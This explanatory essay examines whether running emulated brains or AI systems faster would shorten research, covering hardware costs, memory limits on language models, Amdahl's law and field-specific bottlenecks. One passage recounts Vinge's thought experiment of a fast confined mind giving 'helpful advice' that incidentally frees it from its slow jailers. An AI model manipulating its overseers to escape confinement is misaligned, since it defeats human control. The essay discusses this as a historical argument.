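# Would running minds faster shorten research timelines, and how would firms and governments respond?

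## What does it mean to run a mind faster?

A computer program finishes sooner on a faster computer. If a mind can run as a program, better hardware would let it think the same thoughts in less time and produce results sooner. Writers on the future of technology have discussed this possibility since at least the early 1990s, usually for one of two kinds of mind. One is an emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. The other is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which engineers build and train without copying a brain. Much of the practical interest is in research. Drugs, materials and mathematical proofs take years of skilled thought. A researcher who thought fifty times faster might deliver them in a fraction of the time, but might not, because much of the time in research is spent waiting.

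A few terms keep the discussion straight. Serial speed is how fast one mind takes successive steps of thought, compared with a human doing the same work. Subjective time is time as counted by the amount of thinking a mind has done, and calendar time is time as the outside world counts it. The ratio between them is the speed-up factor:

speed-up factor = subjective time ÷ calendar time

A student whose mind runs at 50x lives 50 years in each calendar year, so a three-year doctorate takes about 22 days (1,096 days ÷ 50). The work doesn't feel hurried to the student, who experiences three full years of reading, false starts and rewriting. This calculation assumes that every part of the doctorate speeds up along with the thinking. If the project includes a cell culture that takes six months to grow, the doctorate takes more than six months however fast the student thinks.

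| Speed-up factor | Subjective time in one calendar day | Calendar time for a three-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10 days | 110 days |
| 50x | 50 days | 22 days |
| 1,000x | 2.7 years | 26 hours |
| 10,000x | 27 years | 2.6 hours |
| 1,000,000x | 2,700 years | 95 seconds |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the best-known picture of the two highest speeds in the table in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage. An emulation at 10,000x reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, which agrees with the table. When a human friend drops a teacup, the fast mind watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (That is generous. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which at 10,000x comes to an hour and a quarter.)

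When a mind runs faster, everything that has not sped up seems slower to it by the same factor, including its tools and colleagues. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) considers an emulated mind that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the world through a video camera. To that mind, the outside world appears to have slowed a thousandfold (quoted in Tomasik, 2011, *Sentience and clock speed*). At 50x, a researcher waits about two subjective days for a human colleague who takes an hour to answer a question, and about three subjective weeks for a ten-hour computation.

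The speed-up factor is easy to define for an emulation, because its speed can be compared with that of the brain it copies. An AI system has no such reference, so the only sensible measure is the time a competent person would need for the same work divided by the time the system takes. This ratio depends heavily on the task. A system may summarise a long report in seconds, then spend an hour on a fault that an experienced engineer would notice immediately. Any single speed-up factor for an AI system is therefore an average over whichever tasks someone chose to include. "Subjective" time here measures the amount of thinking done, whether or not the system experiences anything.

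### Speed, number and quality

A laboratory can get more thinking done by making its researchers think faster, hiring more of them, or hiring better ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares these options to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake in less time, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

Bostrom named each direction. Speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, only much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and adding minds or organising them better improves it. Quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. These names describe extreme cases, but the same distinctions apply to modest gains, such as a mind running at 5x speed or a research group that doubles in size.

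Running one mind faster differs from running more minds, even when the total amount of work is the same. Fifty researchers working for a year and one researcher working at 50x for a year both put in fifty researcher-years. But the fast researcher can spend the thirtieth year building on the results of the twenty-ninth, while fifty people who start together have only one year of one another's results to build on. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a single fact on the internet. A person at 10x finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. For a job that splits into independent parts, such as checking fifty unrelated files, the two arrangements take the same time.

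Large groups can also be slow to react, however much thinking they do in total. The same guide imagines someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retail chain. An employee may try to stop the thief, but no faster than any other individual would. The company as a whole contributes only procedures and incentives that it worked out months or years earlier.

Quality is harder to measure than speed. Nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten, and it is not obvious that extra speed can substitute for quality. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and he plainly thought it would not. The line between speed and quality is less sharp for human minds. Nobody has ever lived long enough to solve a problem that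 takes one person 300 years of continuous thought, but a human-like mind running at 1,000x could finish it in under four months. To an outsider, that would look like a better mind. However, the mind would have to stay productive for three subjective centuries, which may not be possible. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulated minds to grow inflexible with experience and become less effective within a few subjective centuries.

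Real proposals rarely change only the speed, number or quality of minds, partly because software can be copied. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) argues that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range. If so, a computer that can run one mind at 1,000x can instead run about a thousand copies at human speed, and whoever pays for the hardware chooses the mix. In the society Hanson describes, the typical emulation runs at about 1,000x, managers and programmers run fast, and short-lived copies do most of the work. The copies come mainly from the thousand or so most productive people ever scanned, a group he compares to heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

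Proposals about AI also combine speed, number and quality. *AI 2027* is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up its own AI research. Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes on the scenario, lists 200,000 copies of one system running at 30 times human speed in March 2027, and 300,000 copies of its successor at 50 times human speed by September. The successor is also a better researcher than any human, so quality rises along with speed and number. These figures are fictional and are not evidence of what any laboratory does. The 200,000 copies at 30x amount to six million programmers at human speed, but overall progress in the scenario is only four times faster at that point because computing power runs short. If research did speed up fourfold in such a company, nobody could tell from that number how much was due to faster thinking. Finding out would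 require changing only the speed of the minds while holding their number and quality fixed.

Bostrom adds a reason why the blend might not stay fixed. Each kind of superintelligence could in time develop the technology for the other two, so a group that began with speed alone need not end there. (Whether fast minds could go on to make themselves faster still is a separate argument.)

### Emulated brains and AI systems

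*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how to emulate a brain by modelling its small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers first learn how the state of each kind of unit changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They then take one particular brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the computer responds to inputs as the original brain would have. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in.

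No emulation of a human brain exists, and none is close. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) counts complete wiring diagrams for nine worms and two fruit flies. The nearest thing to a human model is a simulation of all 86 billion neurons that researchers at Fudan University in China ran in 2024 on some 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of biological speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. *Building Brains on a Computer*, also by Schons, explains that the team had to guess at the connections between neurons from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. The team also gave each neuron between a fifth and a tenth of the synapses that a real one has. The simulation demonstrated scale but did not emulate a person. Schons, a physician who led a 2025 review of the field, thinks a human emulation is plausible within the next few decades, though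 not the next few years, and considers the shortage of biological data a bigger obstacle than computing power.

Nobody has built an emulation, but AI systems already do part of the research in the leading AI laboratories in 2026. How large a part is disputed. AI systems reach their results by different means from a brain. Schons compares the difference to that between an aeroplane and a bird, which both fly although only one has feathers. A faithful emulation of a good chemist would have all of the chemist's abilities, and its speed could be set separately. An AI system, by contrast, has an uneven mixture of abilities, some far above human level and others below it. Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence requires a system to do everything a human mind can do, so it fits an emulation better than it fits current AI systems.

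### Where the question came from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, discussed faster minds in a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Some had suggested keeping such a machine confined and using only its answers. Vinge replied with a thought experiment: you are locked in a house, and your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do. He argued that over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, and he thought it was the better guide to what was coming.

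A year later, Hanson asked what would happen if emulation arrived before anyone had worked out how to build human-level AI. His "uploads" could run many times faster than ordinary brains. Fast uploads would find computers sluggish and the Earth large, because messages would seem to take so long to cross it. But he expected copying to have the most dramatic consequences, because it would let the population of workers grow as fast as factories could make hardware for them. He doubted that great speed would be worth the price of faster hardware at first, while most co-workers were ordinary humans and most physical processes ran at a pace that suited humans. That would change once uploads formed their own communities and settled on a higher speed.

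*Superintelligence* sorted these ideas into the three forms in 2014 and brought them to a much wider public. *The Age of Em* followed two years later, using Hanson's new word "em" for an emulation, and projected an economy that doubles every few weeks. But Hanson called it a popular myth that fast minds would do much to cause this growth. He gave more weight to stiffer competition, the greater importance of computers, and above all factories that could produce workers as quickly as other equipment.

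Vinge and Hanson were among the writers who did most to raise this question, but Vinge thought the quality of digital minds mattered more than their speed, and Hanson thought their number did. This is a reason to be cautious about the more striking rows of the table above, though it does not settle whether faster minds would speed up research. Hanson's claim is about the growth of a whole economy, and a particular proof or drug could arrive years early without changing the growth rate.

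Three questions remain. How much calendar time would faster thinking save, when research also involves work other than thinking? What harm would follow if discoveries came faster than people and institutions could absorb them? Who would pay for the speed-up, and who would try to forbid it? Vinge believed that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first, and Hanson thought that without worldwide agreement a ban would only postpone the change. A speed-up could find buyers even if it saved little time and did some harm. In *AI 2027*, the other companies trail the leader by three to nine months, and with a gap that small, even a few weeks are worth a lot of money.

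## How fast could a mind run, and what would the speed cost?

Estimates of how fast an emulated brain could run differ by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Hanson thinks a million times human speed is feasible, while a calculation for the chips that AI companies rent today gives about five times human speed. The two estimates assume roughly the same amount of computing per neuron but different kinds of computer. AI systems face a different limit, set more by memory than by arithmetic.

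### Why speed might come cheap

The brain's 86 billion neurons are slow, but they all work at once. In a computer with fewer processors than that, each processor must simulate its share of the neurons one after another before the simulation can move on to the next instant. Doubling the number of processors halves the work each one has to do, so the mind runs twice as fast. The hardware also costs twice as much per hour, so an hour of the mind's own thinking costs the same as before. This is why Hanson expects cost to rise in proportion to speed.

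Hanson argues that the cost of running a mind can rise nearly in proportion to its speed, because the extra speed comes from adding processors rather than raising their clock rate. Chips waste more energy at higher clock rates, so a thousandfold speed-up achieved that way should cost far more than a thousand times as much. Adding processors works until nobody can divide the brain any more finely among them. Beyond that point, only faster circuits can speed up the mind, and cost rises faster than speed. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional the "top cheap" speed.

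*Scales*, a chapter of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, estimates the top speed at which a mind could run cheaply by comparing neurons with circuits. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs, while the fastest circuits Hanson could cite switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needs 10,000 of those switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, it finishes in 15 billionths of a second, about 1.3 million times faster than the neuron. Hanson thinks quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles. He assumes that energy and cooling are cheap enough to make such circuits profitable, and accepts that the top cheap speed could be lower if they aren't.

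Hanson forecasts a far lower typical speed of 1,000x. In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, he allows a factor of four either way, from 250x to 4,000x, and expects the first emulations to run at about human speed. Distance is one reason not to go faster. Hanson reckons that two minds at 1,000x can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to make the round trip over that distance, which a mind at 1,000x experiences as a tenth of a second. At a million times human speed, the same delay would feel like 100 seconds, and the two computers would have to be within 15 metres of each other for a comfortable conversation. Hanson also suggests that typical speeds may fall as cities of emulations grow and signals take longer to cross them.

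### The same brain on today's chips

A simulated brain advances in small steps. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give 0.1 milliseconds of brain time as the typical step. At human speed, then, the computer has 100 microseconds to finish each one. At N times human speed it has less:

time available per step = 100 ÷ N microseconds

How much of that time the arithmetic takes depends on how many neurons each chip simulates. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20,000 of them hold 1.6 petabytes. That is roughly enough to store the state of all the brain's synapses, under optimistic assumptions about compression. Each chip would then simulate 4.3 million neurons. In a model that divides every neuron into five electrical compartments, each neuron takes about 345 arithmetic operations per step, or about 1.5 billion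 per chip. At 130 trillion operations a second, that takes 11 microseconds.

If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the cluster costs $40,000 an hour whatever speed the mind runs at.

| Speed | Time per step | Time left after computing the neurons | Cost of one subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds | $40,000 |
| 2x | 50 microseconds | 39 microseconds | $20,000 |
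| 5x | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds | $8,000 |
| 10x | 10 microseconds | none (1 microsecond short) | not possible |

At 5x, each step leaves nine microseconds for the synapses and for messages between chips, which may be enough. At 10x, computing the neurons alone takes longer than the whole step allows. Up to that limit, extra speed adds nothing to the cost, because the cluster has to be this large just to hold the synapses, and at human speed most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. Even so, an hour of thought at $8,000 costs 40 times as much as an hour from a professional who charges $200.

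The 5x figure is a limit for 20,000 chips, and a richer owner could buy more. With 40,000 chips, each would process half as many neurons and finish in under six microseconds, so 10x might just be possible. The cluster would cost $80,000 an hour, but a subjective hour would still cost $8,000 because cost would rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson described.

Adding chips speeds up a simulation only while the messages between them keep up. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a simplified model of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on up to 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Going from 4,608 nodes to 18,432 made the simulation about 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal fourfold gain. A model half the size reached 93 per cent of the ideal speed at 9,216 nodes but only 71 per cent at 18,432, because each node had too little computation left to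 cover the time spent on messages. That last doubling of the hardware made the smaller model only about 1.5 times faster, so each second of simulated brain activity took about 30 per cent more node-hours. These results show how speed grows with hardware, but they don't establish that the model ran as fast as a living brain.

At 100x, the computer would have one microsecond per step, but a single hop between nodes on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds. That delay would rule out 100x on any cluster of this kind if every message had to arrive before the next step began. The actual limit is less strict because a brain's own signals take time to travel. In Feng and colleagues' model, the average message has about 76 steps in which to arrive, though some have only one, and the program uses the spare time to send messages early.

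Other chips can run much faster, at least on small models. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) report running a standard model of a small patch of cortex at a record 22.7 times real time. They used chips from the British company Graphcore that spread a large memory across the chip, close to the processors. The model has about 77,000 neurons, less than a millionth of the number in a human brain, so it avoids most of the long-distance traffic that a whole brain would generate. Still, it runs at several times the speed that the H100 calculation allows.

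The 5x and million-fold estimates assume similar amounts of computation per neuron but very different hardware. Over the 20 milliseconds that a real neuron takes to react, the H100 calculation uses about 17,000 processor cycles per neuron, which is close to Hanson's 10,000 given how uncertain the question is. But an H100 cycle lasts about half a nanosecond, more than 300 times longer than the switching time Hanson used. Each H100 core also has to simulate about 250 neurons in turn, while Hanson's machine needs something like a separate circuit for every neuron. These two differences multiply to a factor of about 85,000, which explains nearly all of the gap.

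Nobody sells a computer with 86 billion separate neuron circuits. Giving each neuron its own H100 core would take about five million chips, at a cost of $10 million an hour. If messages between cores took no time, the mind would run at about 2,300 times human speed. That is within Hanson's range for a typical emulation, but he describes the typical emulation as a worker on near-subsistence wages, so his forecast depends on hardware that is vastly cheaper as well as faster.

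### How firm are the inputs?

The weakest input is the neuron model, because nobody yet knows how much detail a faithful emulation requires. Zanichelli and colleagues describe five compartments per neuron as moderately complex and note that a highly detailed model could need hundreds. With 200 compartments, the neuron arithmetic would take 40 times longer, and the same 20,000 chips would run the mind at less than a quarter of human speed. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's 2008 roadmap put the computing power needed for a human brain anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second.

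The calculation also assumes that the program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. There are about 170 trillion synapses, and updating all of them at every step would take up 98 per cent of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the shortcut to cut the total computing requirement by several orders of magnitude. That looks too high, because the neurons make up the other 2 per cent of the work and still need an update at every step. Even if the synapses needed no computing at all, the total could fall by a factor of only about 50. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the benefit may shrink in large, densely connected networks where many neurons fire. The 11 microseconds cover only the neurons, so the size of the saving affects how much of the remaining nine microseconds the synapses would use.

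The chip count is less certain than the time per step. In both scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues analyse, the synapses don't change over the long term, so the simulated brain could form no new memories and would be of little use for research at any speed. Adding long-term learning would roughly double the data each synapse needs, which would raise the count to about 40,000 chips. The figure of 20,000 assumes that engineers could delete about half of the synapses, starting with the weakest, without harming the mind, but nobody has tested this on an emulation.

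Feng and colleagues' program saves memory by regenerating synapses from a random-number formula whenever it uses them, instead of storing them. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use by nearly four-fifths in their tests. The method works because the synapses in their model are random to begin with and never change. It won't work for a particular person's synapses, because they hold what that person has learned and no short formula will reproduce them.

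Zanichelli and colleagues also assume that the links between chips do not slow the simulation, but warn that in practice they might. Every two years, peak processing power has grown roughly threefold, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, those rates compound to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. An emulation would therefore gain much less from ordinary progress in chips than the growth in peak processing power suggests.

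### Why AI systems wait for memory

An H100's clock runs at nearly two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second. That ratio, in the millions, overstates how much faster than people AI could think, because one cycle completes only a tiny part of a thought. A large language model performs billions of operations to produce one word, in layers that each need the output of the one before. More processors can share the work within a layer, but they can't start on layer 40 until layer 39 has finished. Clock rates have also risen little in the past twenty years. Most of the growth in computing power has come from doing more operations in parallel, which helps a company run bigger models, or more of them, but does less to speed up any one model.

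Language models produce text in tokens, pieces of text averaging about two-thirds of an English word. The model needs each token before it can choose the next, so it must write them one at a time. Reading is quicker because all the tokens of a document are there from the start, so the model can process them together. To produce each token, the processors must use all of the model's active weights, the learned numbers that take part in that step. The weights are far too large to fit in the small, fast memory beside an H100's processors, so the chip has to read them again from its main memory for every token.

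Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of active weights and runs on eight H100s, which can together read 26.8 terabytes a second:

100 GB ÷ 26.8 TB per second = 3.7 milliseconds per token, or at most about 270 tokens a second

The arithmetic for that token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. For the rest of the time the processors are waiting.

A company can use the idle processors by serving many users at once, because the chips can read the weights once to produce the next token for every user. But each conversation also takes up memory that the chips have to read. The table assumes one gigabyte per conversation, $16 an hour for the eight chips, and no other delays.

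| Users sharing the eight chips | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | $17 |
| 16 | 231 | $1.20 |
| 64 | 163 | $0.42 |
| 256 | 75 | $0.23 |

A user who moves from the most crowded arrangement to a private one gets tokens 3.5 times faster but pays about 70 times more for each, which is far from Hanson's proportional cost. The price difference is probably smaller in real services, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and different users need different ones, which makes sharing less efficient. But a company that wants the most work from its chips will still run each copy of the model slowly.

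Adding chips can help because each one has fewer weights to read. With 64 chips instead of eight, the reading time falls to about half a millisecond. However, the chips have to exchange results as the calculation passes from layer to layer. If a model needs 200 exchanges per token and each takes five microseconds, the exchanges add a millisecond, and the user gets about 680 tokens a second. Eight times the hardware therefore gives about 2.5 times the speed. Companies can also use chips with enough memory beside the processors to hold the weights, or have a small model guess several tokens ahead and let the large model check them in one pass. The simplest way to go faster is to use a smaller model, though this lowers quality somewhat.

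Actual speeds broadly match these calculations. In early 2026, commercial services typically delivered between 50 and 300 tokens a second to each user of a large model. A few exceeded 1,000 by using chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory. These ranges are rough, and any one model's speed varies with how busy the service is and how long the conversation has become. If memory bandwidth keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 every two years, the speed limit for a model of fixed size will double about every three years, but companies may use much of that gain to run larger models.

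### How many tokens make a thought?

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little under four tokens a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 27 times faster than speech. By the same measure, the researchers in *AI 2027* that run at 50 times human speed would need about 190 tokens a second, a rate some services already deliver.

But people don't think at the speed they talk. A chess player can study a position for a minute without putting anything into words, and an experienced engineer may see in a moment what a model takes thousands of tokens to work out. A model also does some of its thinking without writing it down, in the layers of calculation behind each token. The calculation per token is limited, so a model that needs to think for longer generally has to write more. The number of tokens is therefore a fair measure of how much thinking a model has done, but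 no fixed number of tokens equals a minute of human thought.

Timing a person and a model on the same job avoids that problem, but even at a fixed raw speed, the ratio depends on how many tokens the model generates to finish the job. Suppose a person needs four hours to write a 2,000-word memo, which comes to about 3,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes it in 30 seconds and is 480 times faster. If the model first produces 30,000 tokens of working notes, the job takes five and a half minutes and the ratio drops to about 44. If it then has to discard two such attempts and start again each time, the ratio drops to about 15.

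Many jobs also involve waiting for something other than the model. For example, a programming task might take an engineer four hours, while a model would need to write 60,000 tokens and run 20 minutes of software tests. At 100 tokens a second, the model would write for ten minutes and finish in half an hour, eight times faster than the engineer. At 1,000 tokens a second, it would write for one minute and finish in 21 minutes, so writing ten times faster would shorten the job by only 30%.

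## How much of a research project would faster thinking shorten?

In the programming example, the wait for software tests limited how much time a faster model could save. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. Suppose thinking takes up a share f of a research project's calendar time, and thinking becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same. Then:

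overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

A ten-year project that is half thinking and half waiting would take 5.1 years for a researcher who runs at 50 times normal speed. The five years of thinking would shrink to a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, but the five years of waiting would remain.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Calendar time at 5x | At 50x | At 1,000x | If thinking took no time |
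|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 years | 5.1 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 2.8 years | 1.2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.99 | 2.1 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |

Extra speed soon saves little time unless the project is almost all thinking. For the project that is 50 per cent thinking, going from 50x to 1,000x saves only five more weeks. At 50x, a project of the same original length that is 90 per cent thinking finishes nearly four years earlier.

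The share f counts only thinking on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. A biologist who writes a paper while her cells grow won't finish the project sooner by writing faster. Speeding up the thinking can also change which steps are on the critical path. If a project needs eight months of theory and, alongside it, six months of laboratory work, a team at 50x finishes the theory in five days. The laboratory work then becomes the critical path, and the project takes six months instead of eight.

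### A model with money in it

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps and a fixed staff, but a real laboratory that saves money on one step can spend it on another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones builds this into a model of how fast a laboratory can make progress on a given budget.

The model treats research as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. The laboratory gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply, then divides its budget among the tasks to get the fastest progress. Three quantities determine how much AI helps: the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A single number, θ, measures the last of these by setting how the tasks combine:

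rate of progress ∝ (average of task output^θ)^(1/θ)

At θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, and excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. At θ = −1 it is a harmonic mean, in which the weakest tasks count most. Jones gives the example of two equally important inputs that both start at 1. If one of them grows without limit, so does the ordinary average, but the harmonic mean stays below 2.

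About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if θ = −1 and everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5, since a third of the work would no longer take any time. The other factor of 1.5 comes from the budget, because the money that used to go on machines can now go on people, giving the remaining tasks 1.5 times the spending. All of Jones's ceilings for θ = −1 split into two equal factors in this way.

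| What becomes infinitely productive | Jones's ceiling | Ceiling if money cannot hurry the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 1.44x | 1.2x |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 2.25x | 1.5x |
| The same, plus a quarter of what people now do | 4x | 2x |
| The same, plus 90 per cent of what people now do | 225x | 15x |

The 225x in the last row requires the laboratory to spend fifteen times as much on each task that people still do, and to get fifteen times the output. Extra staff might achieve that for some tasks, though people working on the same problem get in one another's way. More spending can't make a mouse age faster, so the right-hand column is the safer guide to calendar time wherever the remaining tasks consist of waiting.

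Jones also measures productivity per dollar. If a mind at 50x costs 50 times as much per hour, as Hanson expects, it is no more productive in this model than a mind at 1x. The laboratory would get its results sooner but also spend its budget sooner. The model is more useful for showing that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. By Jones's calculation, these systems could not speed up a field tenfold unless they took over about half of the tasks that human researchers do now. If they took over 60 per cent of those tasks, they would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines to reach a tenfold speedup, but at 80 per cent they would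 have to be only about 10 times as productive. Amodei himself expects the gains from intelligence to vary a great deal from one field to another.

The estimate that θ is about −1 is uncertain. It comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who compared research teams in hundreds of fields and found a negative θ in all of them, with a median near −1. But they varied the people on the team, and nobody knows whether the same number holds when one input improves a millionfold. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, has not sped up in anything like that proportion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same could happen even at θ = 0, where bottlenecks are much milder. If matrix calculations made up only 1 per cent of economic research, a millionfold improvement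 in them would then raise progress by just 15 per cent. The example shows that something else holds economics back, but not how strong the bottlenecks are.

### What each field has to wait for

Pure mathematics involves less waiting than any other field, because mathematicians need no laboratory and a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Karthik Duraisamy guesses that 90 per cent of what holds mathematics back is insight and routine labour that AI could speed up, which would limit the overall speedup to 10x. The limit could be far higher if the project ends with a correct proof, since nearly all of that work is thought. But if other mathematicians must also understand and accept the proof, the project has to wait for them to read it at human speed.

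Programmers wait for programs to compile, for tests to run and for colleagues to approve their changes. They also wait for users, who may take months to find a fault. Faster computers shorten the first two waits, and another fast mind could in principle do the approving, but the wait for users is harder to shorten.

In medicine, the longest waits are for enrolling patients and following their progress. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients from ten hospitals, each hospital enrols five a month, and doctors follow every patient for a year. Enrolment takes 20 months, so the trial lasts 32. If researchers also need six months to plan the trial and analyse the results, faster thinking can shorten the project from 38 months to 32 at most. Using forty hospitals would cut enrolment to five months, saving 15 months instead of six.

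When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that most trials fail because the drug does not work, Amodei suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. His suggestion has some merit, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, which would cut enrolment in the example above from 20 months to five. But the year of follow-up would remain, so a one-year trial is realistic only where doctors can see the benefit within a few months. This gain would also come from better thinking, which faster thinking may or may not produce.

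Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, rejects Amodei's forecast and argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. Her example is osteoporosis, where researchers have good ways to test drugs before they reach people, but the cost of large trials still puts investors off (reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, February 2026). She also describes a circular problem in which AI needs rich data from patients before it can design much better drugs, and those data come from trials.

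AI has already changed the early stages of drug research. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape in seconds, which once took a doctoral student years. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones compared research to a corridor of closed doors and said that such systems label the doors without finishing the work behind them. Duraisamy adds that AlphaFold learned from data that took perhaps 100,000 doctoral students' years to collect, so much of the waiting came before the system existed. Michael Santoro (2026) reports that 2026 is the first year a sizeable group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase 3, the large trials that establish whether a drug works. Those trials take several years. Some companies now apply AI to the trials themselves, including Formation Bio, described in Perrigo's *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (2026).

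Duraisamy's lowest guess is for commercial aviation, where he thinks AI could speed up about 30 per cent of the work. That limits the overall speedup to 1.4x, because manufacturers must still build prototypes, fly them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators. He offers all these shares as rough illustrations and accepts that they could change as AI improves.

### The wait to build an emulation

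The first human brain emulation would be a research project with long physical waits of its own. Suppose AI systems far more capable than people did all the design and analysis, and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment. A rough schedule might look like this:

| Step | What takes the time | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change as they learn | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches | 3 to 12 months |
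| Test the method on mice | The team scans at least one mouse brain, emulates it, compares its behaviour with a real mouse's, and corrects mistakes | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, and imaging follows | 2 to 4 months |

The steps take 7 to 20 months in total, and they mostly have to happen in this order. A mouse emulation means little until researchers know the rules by which neurons change, and nobody should scan a person before the method works on a mouse. Because the scan destroys the brain, a team that later finds it failed to record an important molecule has to start again with another brain.

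Spending more money can shorten some steps. Scanning a human brain in a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes, and doing it in three months would take about four times as many. But more money wouldn't make neurons mature faster. A two-month wait for one batch would feel like more than eight years to a mind running at 50 times normal speed.

Even so, 20 months is short. Schons has guessed that people might build the first human emulation in the late 2040s, or decades after that. The schedule above would be 12 to 34 times faster than a twenty-year wait. Faster thinking would account for only part of that speedup, because the schedule also assumes $10 billion, while the field now receives perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process so much, since it has dozens of interdependent steps, any of which can fail.

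### Could fast minds redesign the experiments?

In the ten-year project that was half waiting, a researcher running at 50x speed lives through 255 subjective years and spends 250 of them waiting. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it would be strange to spend all that time idle. They accept that minds a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster, but they expect such minds to notice that experiments are the bottleneck and work on that problem.

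More time to think can reduce the time a project spends waiting for experiments. A researcher can sometimes find the answer in old data and skip the experiment, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. Many quick, unreliable tests run side by side can replace a slow one. A single complicated experiment can answer several questions at once, if the researcher has time to analyze the results. And an engineer who can't decide between ten theories can sometimes build a device that works whichever of them is true.

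Reducing the waiting time, if it works, would shorten a project far more than extra speed would. In the same ten-year project at 50x, infinitely fast thinking would save only five weeks of the remaining 5.1 years. Halving the waiting time would cut the total to 2.6 years, and reducing it to a tenth would cut the total to about seven months.

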